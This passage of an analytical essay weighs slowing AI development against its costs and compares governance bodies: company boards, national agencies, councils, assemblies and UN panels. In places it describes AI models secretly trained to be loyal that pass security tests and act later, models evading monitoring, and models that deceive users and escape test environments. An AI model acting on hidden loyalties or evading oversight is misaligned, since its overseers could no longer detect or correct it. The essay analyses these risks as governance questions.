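The weak point in Acemoglu and Lensman's argument is the assumption that evidence arrives at the same rate however many industries use the technology. If people discover most of its faults by using it, adopting it slowly also delays that discovery. Acemoglu and Lensman recognise this and suggest experiments in a few industries as a subject for later work. Their argument is also about using AI, not training it, so a government could follow their advice by keeping AI out of power grids while developers went on building stronger models.

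### The case for people alive today

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, considers only the interests of people who already exist. He compares superintelligence to risky surgery for a fatal illness, because everyone alive will otherwise die. People have about 40 years left on average. If superintelligence kept everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old, they could expect about 1,400 more years. A person who simply wants the longest expected life should prefer developing superintelligence immediately to never developing it if the chance of extinction is below 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years, the limit would be 33%.

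Bostrom then allows for waiting while researchers make AI safer. The best delay depends on the starting risk and on how quickly it falls.

| Risk of extinction at the start | Risk falls 1% a year | Risk falls 10% a year | Risk falls 50% a year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | No delay | No delay | 7 months |
| 20% | No delay | 8 months | 2.6 years |
| 50% | No delay | 9.4 years | 3.9 years |
| 80% | 14.3 years | 13.8 years | 4.6 years |

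(Each percentage is a share of the remaining risk, so a fall of 10% takes a 20% risk to 18% in the first year.)

If safety research is slow, waiting usually reduces the danger too little to justify the deaths that occur in the meantime, and if it is very fast, only a short wait is needed. But even in this model, which is about as favourable to speed as any in the debate, the best choice is to wait for years if the danger is high and researchers are making good progress.

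It also exaggerates the cost of a short wait. Bostrom turns 40 remaining years into a constant 2.5% chance of dying each year, as if children died as often as their great-grandparents. His own figure of 170,000 deaths a day implies about 0.75%. His formula for the best delay is

(1/r) × ln[p(m + r)/(m − n)],

where m is the yearly death rate before superintelligence, n is the rate afterwards and r is the continuous rate at which the risk p falls. With m at 0.75% instead of 2.5%, the best delay for a 20% risk that falls by 10% a year rises from eight months to about eleven years. The exact answer would be somewhat shorter, because people now alive will die at a higher rate as they age.

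On the forum LessWrong, readers objected to the premise of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. One argued that people want their children to have happy lives and humanity to continue, and that a count of life-years leaves most of that out. Bostrom replied that he was working out what one moral view implies, and that this view might be only part of the right one. That is a fair defence of the paper, but it also means nobody should treat the 97% as a guide to policy. Another reader complained that Bostrom had neglected ordinary research on ageing. The paper does accept that a breakthrough in that research would justify a much longer wait, since fewer people would die in the meantime.

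Bostrom and Jones both arrive at high limits because AI makes lives much longer in their models. If it only makes people rich, Jones's limit falls to about 5%, and giving more weight to the future lowers it further. But if AI also halves the death rate, giving more weight to the future raises the limit above 90%, because future generations would live longer too. Acemoglu and Lensman recommend patience because people can't undo some damage and evidence arrives while they wait. Their result doesn't assume any fear of risk or any chance of extinction.

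### Speeding up the safe uses

A regime could reduce the cost of restraint by promoting low-risk uses of AI. Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, proposed a version of this approach in 2023 and called it defensive acceleration. He wants societies to develop protective technologies faster than those that help attackers, and prefers technologies that don't concentrate power. His examples include better indoor air filtering against epidemics and more secure software. In 2025 he added that if this was not enough, governments might need a way to cut the world's computing power sharply for a year or two.

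Acemoglu and Lensman propose a similar approach, a "regulatory sandbox", in which low-risk industries may use a new technology freely while high-risk ones have to wait until a set date. They prove that, in their model, some version of this rule always gives better results than leaving companies alone.

In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a June 2026 essay, Amodei wants stricter rules for frontier models but a quicker regulatory process for medicines that AI helps to discover. A drug candidate typically spends seven to eight years with American or European regulators. Amodei suggests that regulators prepare to accept AI predictions in place of some animal tests, and computer-generated comparison groups in place of some patients, once these methods work. Saving a year this way would make up for a year's slowdown in discovery. Patients would gain most from the reform without the slowdown, but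 even with the slowdown they would be no worse off than they are today.

Air filters, vaccine factories and faster trials are easy to separate from dangerous AI because they don't require a new frontier model. Specialised AI is harder to separate, since a program that designs useful proteins might also design toxins. General models are the hardest. In July, safeguards on commercial models blocked Hugging Face's staff from using them to study the attack, but loosening those safeguards would also have helped the next attacker.

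A developer can also give a model to vetted hospitals and security teams before anyone else, much as trusted partners were the first to regain access to Anthropic's Mythos in June. This works for defenders vetted in advance, but a small company that has just discovered a break-in is unlikely to be one of them.

The waiting period that Amodei proposed in November is a more promising way to separate uses. It would hold a new model back only from the company's own AI research, the use most likely to speed up the race, so patients would lose very little at first. But it would not make the model any safer, and a model with dangerous aims of its own would still be dangerous even if a hospital was using it to work on a vaccine.

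### What the extra time would buy

Amodei believes that an extra year or two of alignment work could greatly reduce the danger. The delay could be worthwhile even if he is only partly right. If a two-year delay reduces the value of AI by 1.5% and the risk starts at 10%, the work only has to lower the risk to about 8.6% to make up for that loss.

Anthropic's alignment researchers wrote in 2025 that a "definitive" solution to the problem "could easily take many years". Lifland also expects it to take longer than a year or two, even with AI speeding up the research. Much of the risk could still be removed sooner, because the first half of a risk may be much easier to remove than the last tenth.

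The break-even rule can also help decide when to stop waiting. If each further year means a 1% loss and removes a tenth of the remaining risk, waiting is no longer worthwhile once the risk falls to about 9%. If each year removes half the remaining risk, the threshold is about 2%. Many people would find a 9% chance of extinction intolerable, and anyone who cares about future generations has good reason to wait longer.

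Others fear that a slowdown would leave safety researchers without the models they most need to study. Sam Bowman, a researcher at Anthropic, wrote in *The Checklist* (2024) that staying close to the frontier, within strict safety limits, was perhaps the company's top priority at this stage, because its safety research depends largely on access to frontier technology. The argument suits a company that sells frontier models, but it has some force, since researchers can't study a kind of deception that no existing model is capable of.

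In a later version of his model, Bostrom supposes that safety research speeds up once people have the actual system to work on, with risk falling at 70% a year for about four months and then at 25% a year for another year. These 16 months would cut the risk almost in half. At the 5% a year he assumes for earlier research in some scenarios, the same improvement would take more than 12 years. He recommends being "swift to harbor, slow to berth", which means moving quickly towards AGI and then pausing before using it widely.

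Those rates are assumptions, and the plan requires people to keep a very capable system under control while they study it. In July, OpenAI failed to control much weaker systems. The pause would also come when the pressure to continue was greatest, because the developer would have a finished product and its rivals, as Bostrom notes, would be only a few months behind. Today's models already deceive their users and break out of test environments, so researchers could learn a great deal from them first.

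Carlsmith, in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, thinks a wiser civilisation would slow down considerably, even though this would delay AI's benefits. He works at Anthropic but is giving his own views. He points out that a ban on nearly all AI development could stop the alignment research it was meant to make time for. A regime would have to allow that research while preventing its use to build stronger models, which is difficult when the same experiment can serve both purposes.

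Companies would also have to use a slowdown to work on safety. If they spent two years mostly improving training methods, the public would wait longer for AI's benefits and then face a more capable model with little more protection than before.

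## Who would control the regime

Only a powerful authority could make companies use a slowdown to work on safety. Its officials would have to enter data centres, read developers' code and order people to stop work. Under plans such as MAGIC, the authority would also run the only frontier AI project allowed. Anyone who gained control of it could do more harm with AI than the head of a company that still has rivals.

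### How a small group could seize power

A coup normally needs many people's help. When Soviet hardliners tried to take power in August 1991, elite troops refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed within three days. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that advanced AI could remove the need for this help, even in an established democracy.

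A president or general could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey only one person, leaving nobody to refuse an order. The head of an AI project could train models to be secretly loyal to them. Such models might pass every security test, enter military use and act on that loyalty only later. A few senior people could also keep the best models for themselves and use them to plan strategy, design weapons and break into computers while everyone else had weaker ones.

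A containment regime could make these dangers smaller or larger. A cap on model capabilities would leave less power to seize, and inspectors who examine training might find a secret loyalty trained into a model. But a monopoly project would give its leaders exclusive access to the best models, and rivals would have no comparable model to use in resisting them. This is a strong argument for slowing several developers down instead of merging them.

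Davidson and his co-authors want developers to forbid their models to help with a coup, whoever asks, and to enforce the rule against their own executives. They also want auditors to look for secret loyalties in the models, and developers to share their strongest systems with several parties. Governments should set principles for their own use of AI, oversee AI projects more closely and buy AI for critical systems from several suppliers, so that one compromised model cannot control a whole army.

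Legislators could write most of this into a licence. Sharing a powerful model is harder, because each extra party that holds it could misuse or lose it, though courts and legislators could be given supervised use without holding the weights. Audits have limits too. In a 2025 experiment, Anthropic researchers gave a model a hidden aim and asked four teams to find it. Three succeeded, and the one that failed had no access to the model's weights or training data. All four knew the model had a hidden aim, which an ordinary auditor would not know.

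In *The Coming Wave*, Suleyman warns of a different misuse of power. Governments afraid of a catastrophe could try to prevent it by watching everyone, which he considers a dystopia in its own right. How much surveillance a regime needs depends on its rules; a ban on research, for example, needs far more than a limit on chips.

Surveillance powers also tend to be used beyond their original purpose. After the attacks of September 2001, Congress let investigators demand business records relevant to terrorism. The government secretly relied on that law to collect records of most Americans' phone calls, and the public learned the extent of this only when Edward Snowden, a contractor, leaked documents in 2013. But the law had an expiry date, which forced Congress to vote on it in 2015, and Congress ended the bulk collection.

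### Private control today

A public authority should be compared with the present arrangement, in which a few companies control the best models. Two special shares control Anthropic, according to the *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) it filed on 26 October, before going public. Neither share carries a claim on the company's profits. One belongs to a holding company of the seven co-founders and has 50.1% of the vote on general shareholder matters. The other belongs to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees are meant to have no financial stake in the company. The trustees can elect and remove a majority of the directors, while the founders' share normally decides the remaining seats.

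Anthropic's founders could hold their power for decades. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that it ends once the holding company has had fewer than three of the seven founders for 90 days. Until then, a founder can give away 98% of their shares and keep a say over the controlling vote, and new shares can't dilute that vote. If most of the founders can't agree how to vote, their votes are split in the same proportions as those of public shareholders.

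The power of Anthropic's trust has no end date, but *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule it, and that the trust will run the company once enough founders have left. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) reports that the agreement governing the trust was not public in early October, before the filing. The trustees choose their own successors. In October the trustees were the head of a health charity, the head of a national security think tank, the former Federal Reserve chairman Ben Bernanke and a Harvard physicist, with a fifth seat empty. Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like a body for good corporate governance, not AI safety.

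Accounts differ on whether the trust can halt company decisions. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026) says it can. But Popular AI's *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (2026) points out that, according to the filing, the trustees have no authority over daily management or strategy. Trustees who objected to a training run would have to persuade the directors or replace them.

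Even a board with clear authority may be unable to enforce its decisions. OpenAI's directors fired Sam Altman on 17 November 2023. He returned four days later, after employees revolted and investors applied heavy pressure, and most of the directors who had removed him left (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *As Anthropic Goes Public*). Anthropic's trustees are better protected from shareholders, but they would still depend on staff who own shares and could leave for a rival.

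This structure probably gives Anthropic more room to turn down profit than an ordinary company has. It does not make the company's decisions collective, because nobody outside can vote out the trustees or the founders.

### Rules that decide whether control is collective

A public authority can be just as closed, depending partly on who may start a restriction and who may lift it. One official should be able to stop a dangerous run within hours, since a committee may need weeks to meet. A larger group should then decide whether to keep or lift the restriction. MIRI's draft treaty follows this approach by limiting emergency orders to 30 days, which keeps a false alarm from doing much damage.

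Expiry dates work better for officials' powers than for safety limits. If a cap on training expired automatically, a deadlocked council would let it lapse without having decided to remove it. A review with a compulsory vote would avoid this and still make members defend the cap in public.

The choice between a majority and a veto is harder, as the dispute over the Baruch Plan showed. Suppose nine members vote on whether to approve a training run, and each independently has a 20% chance of misjudging it.

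| Votes needed to approve | Chance of approving a dangerous run | Chance of blocking a safe one |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5 of 9 | 2% | 2% |
| 7 of 9 | 0.03% | 26% |
| 9 of 9 (each has a veto) | Almost zero | 87% |

If one in ten disputed runs is dangerous, requiring seven votes for approval instead of five is worthwhile when approving a dangerous run does more than about 113 times the harm of blocking a safe one. Many people who fear a catastrophe would put the ratio far higher. But members who all rely on the same flawed report will make the same mistake, and a government may vote for its own companies regardless of the evidence. If the body must vote to stop a run rather than to approve it, a veto protects the run, which was Baruch's worry.

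Inspectors should report what they find and let others decide how to respond. Otherwise they may be lenient with companies to show that their own rules work. The International Atomic Energy Agency separates the two jobs. Its inspectors report to a board of 35 governments, none of which has a veto. In February 2006 the board voted 27 to 3, with five abstentions, to report Iran to the UN Security Council. The Council's five permanent members do have vetoes, so a majority could establish the facts but not impose a penalty.

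As with licensing, outsiders can check a decision only if the authority publishes its evidence and lets a court see whatever it keeps secret. Courts can't judge whether a model is safe, but they can check whether officials followed the law and considered the evidence. International bodies usually don't face even this limited review. In 2008 the European Union's highest court struck down measures that froze a Saudi businessman's assets based on a UN committee's decision, because he had never seen the evidence against him. The UN created an ombudsperson the following year to review such cases. A treaty on AI could include a tribunal to review decisions from the start.

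Countries without frontier developers would also bear the consequences of a disaster. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) summarises a UN panel's report that the United States has about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, and China about 15%. If votes were allocated in proportion to computing power, the United States would win every majority vote alone. The United States and China might ignore a decision to stop their work if it were made by a vote in which every country counted equally.

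The fund that helps poorer countries comply with the Montreal Protocol offers a compromise. Its committee has seven richer and seven poorer members, and if they can't reach consensus, a decision needs two-thirds of the votes, including a majority of each group. An AI council could use the same rule for countries with and without frontier developers. But with only two countries in the first group, each of them would have a veto.

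### One disputed training run

Suppose a company wants to start a three-month training run. One team of evaluators thinks the company's monitoring would catch a model that tried to deceive its overseers. Another team has found that an earlier model evaded similar monitoring in one test out of twenty, and wants a two-month delay to fix this. The table compares a company board with fairly well-designed versions of a national agency and an intergovernmental council.

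| Question | Company board | National agency | Intergovernmental council |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who can stop the run at once? | Executives or directors | The agency's head | The chief inspector, for 30 days |
| Who can approve it? | A majority of directors | A panel of commissioners | Seven of nine governments |
| Who gathers the evidence? | Evaluators the company invited | Evaluators the agency licenses | A separate inspectorate |
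| Who sees all of it? | Whoever the company chooses | Courts and a committee of the legislature | All nine governments and a tribunal |
| Who can appeal? | Shareholders, in narrow cases | The company, and others if the law allows | Member governments |
| What say do people abroad have? | None | None | A vote through their government, if it has a seat |

The company would probably decide fastest, though on a board like Anthropic's the decision could depend on a vacant seat. In early October, four of the seven seats were for directors elected by the trust, but one of the four was vacant, and loops notes that the chief executive, Dario Amodei, breaks ties. If the trust's three directors had wanted a delay and the other three had not, he would have decided. He might well have chosen the delay, but he would have been judging his own company's plan. By law, the directors of a public benefit corporation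 such as Anthropic must weigh the interests of people their decisions affect. But only shareholders can sue them for failing to do so, and courts rarely second-guess directors who were informed and had no personal conflict.

A national agency could refuse a training run without losing money, and voters could eventually replace the politicians who appointed its commissioners. However, a company that is refused permission has a strong incentive to sue, while a citizen who objects to an approval usually can't, because American courts require proof of a concrete injury. Over time, commissioners may learn that refusing is riskier for them than approving. Legislators could correct this by giving a public advocate the right to appeal approvals and letting a judge suspend the run during the appeal. Without such rules, the agency could have the kind of unchecked discretion that American officials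 have used over model releases.

The council is the only one of the three that represents people in other countries, but it would find this case the hardest. Under MIRI's draft, China and the United States would both have to agree, and either might refuse because its own companies were behind. Even with a seven-vote rule, three friendly governments could delay a rival's training run and claim they were being cautious. Allowing refusal only for a short list of reasons that a tribunal could check would limit such obstruction.

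A national agency with good rights of appeal seems the best of the three for settling a dispute about one monitoring system. The two months matter more to the company than to the world, and the agency can look closely at the evidence. A council has a better claim to decide how large a training run any country may attempt, since other countries would bear much of the risk.

### Legislatures and citizens' assemblies

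A legislature can decide which risks developers need permission to take, fund the inspectors and question them, though it can't review every training run. Committees with security clearance already examine secret intelligence work in many democracies, and a similar committee could read the evidence that an AI authority withholds from the public. But legislators have little time to learn the subject, and companies can afford to lobby them.

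Citizens' assemblies try to deal with both problems. Organisers draw members by lot to roughly resemble the population, and give them time to question experts before they vote. Ireland's assembly on abortion had 99 members and a chair, and spent five weekends on the subject in 2016 and 2017. It recommended a much more liberal law than most politicians had expected, and in the 2018 referendum 66.4% of voters chose to lift the constitutional ban. The assembly worked partly because parliament took up its proposals and the whole electorate had the final say. In France, President Macron promised to pass on the proposals of a 150-member climate convention unfiltered, but the government and parliament weakened or dropped many of them.

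Several trials have applied the idea to AI. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation, asked about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on rules for a chatbot. They produced 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes, and Anthropic trained an experimental model on the result. The company later added one principle from the exercise, on respect for disabled people, to the rules for its commercial Claude models. Also in 2023, Meta ran a forum with Stanford University in which 1,545 people from Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States discussed how chatbots should behave. During Belgium's presidency of the EU Council in 2024, 60 randomly chosen residents of the country met over three weekends to give non-binding advice on Europe's approach to AI.

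The effect on policy has therefore been slight, and the companies chose the questions in their own trials. Neither company asked participants to decide whether it should slow down. A public authority could ask an assembly something more useful, such as how much delay to accept for a given reduction in risk. Ordinary people can answer that question as well as engineers can because it is about values, but they are less able to judge whether a particular monitoring system works.

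An assembly also needs protection from its organisers, who can steer members through their choice of experts. With 100 members, the sampling error is about ten percentage points, so a narrow vote cannot show what the country thinks. A recommendation supported by 80 members deserves much more weight than one supported by 52. Legislators could promise in advance to hold a public vote on any proposal supported by at least 80 members.

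### What opinion polls can settle

Polls reach more people but give them less time to think. The AP-NORC Center for Public Affairs Research interviewed 2,140 people between 24 and 28 September and published the results on 8 October, with a margin of error of 2.9 points. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 64% of American adults held the view in its title, as did 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans. Another 27% of adults thought the pace was about right and 8% thought it was too slow, according to *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026).

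Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) had already put the figure at 63% in February, with 16% unsure. The surveys offered different answer choices, so the comparison is rough, but the summer's break-ins don't seem to have created the concern. The surveys give little support to a politician who claims that the public wants faster AI.

It is much less clear what people would want instead. About eight in ten respondents said it was very or extremely important for the government to keep AI under human control, but about half said the same of promoting innovation, and slightly fewer of competing with China. Respondents did not have to choose between these aims. People also worry about different things. Ron Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota, told Ortutay and Sanders that his main concern was losing his job to self-driving trucks. An international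 halt to superintelligence might not stop those trucks from being used.

The polls also show no agreement on who should be in charge. In the AP-NORC survey, 23% trusted the Democrats more on AI, 21% trusted the Republicans more, and 39% trusted neither party to do a good job. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) found that in December 2025 eight in ten registered voters wanted careful development, but few agreed on who should regulate it. These answers, all from Americans, show support for restraint in general but not for giving any particular official the power to impose it.

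### The United Nations and overlapping institutions

The body with the widest membership, the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance, has the least power. All 193 UN member states could take part in its first meeting, held in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, alongside companies, researchers and campaign groups. In the more than 1,500 written submissions received beforehand, governments ranked help building their own AI capacity first, while most other groups put safety first. Giving every country a seat would therefore change a regime's priorities as well as its votes.

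The Dialogue can discuss AI but can't inspect a data centre or stop a training run. Its mandate covers only one more session, in New York in May 2027. The White House adviser sent to Geneva by the United States spoke mainly about adoption and economic growth. Tanner and colleagues summarised a later meeting, where participants thought the Dialogue had given poorer countries their first proper chance to shape global rules, though some found it abstract.

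The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members from all five UN regions and a three-year mandate. The panel warned in its first report that by the time evidence of a danger is clear, it may be too late to act. Yet its co-chairs, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa, declined to recommend policies because they thought doing so would politicise the evidence. It is sensible to separate inspection from rule-making in this way, and a treaty body could use the panel's findings. But the panel has no right to examine companies' internal models, so it would struggle to judge a dispute like the one over the training run.

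*Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence*, a 2024 Carnegie Endowment paper, argues that no single institution could do everything AI governance requires. It predicts a "regime complex", a set of overlapping bodies with none in charge of the others. Together they would build scientific understanding, set standards, share AI's benefits and protect collective security. Membership would vary by task, since nearly every country should have access to the science but only a few may be able to agree on military limits. Governments can start with declarations and shared standards before they can agree on a treaty.

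Overlapping institutions would also help guard against a coup, because someone who captured one would not control the rest. But the Carnegie paper acknowledges that bodies with no common leadership can leave gaps or repeat each other's work, and that a dissatisfied country can turn to a friendlier body or create its own.

Rival institutions are already appearing. By July 2026, 29 countries, none of them Western, had signed an agreement to set up China's World AI Cooperation Organization. The American-led Pax Silica initiative, which aims to secure supplies of chips and minerals, had 24 members. Neither restrains frontier development. If each set its own safety rules, a country could choose whichever rules suited its companies.

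The case for having several institutions is good for research, standards and aid, but weaker for deciding whether to stop a training run. Several bodies can gather evidence about a run, and any of them might warn that it is dangerous. However, the rules have to make one body's refusal final, or a developer that is turned down can apply to another.
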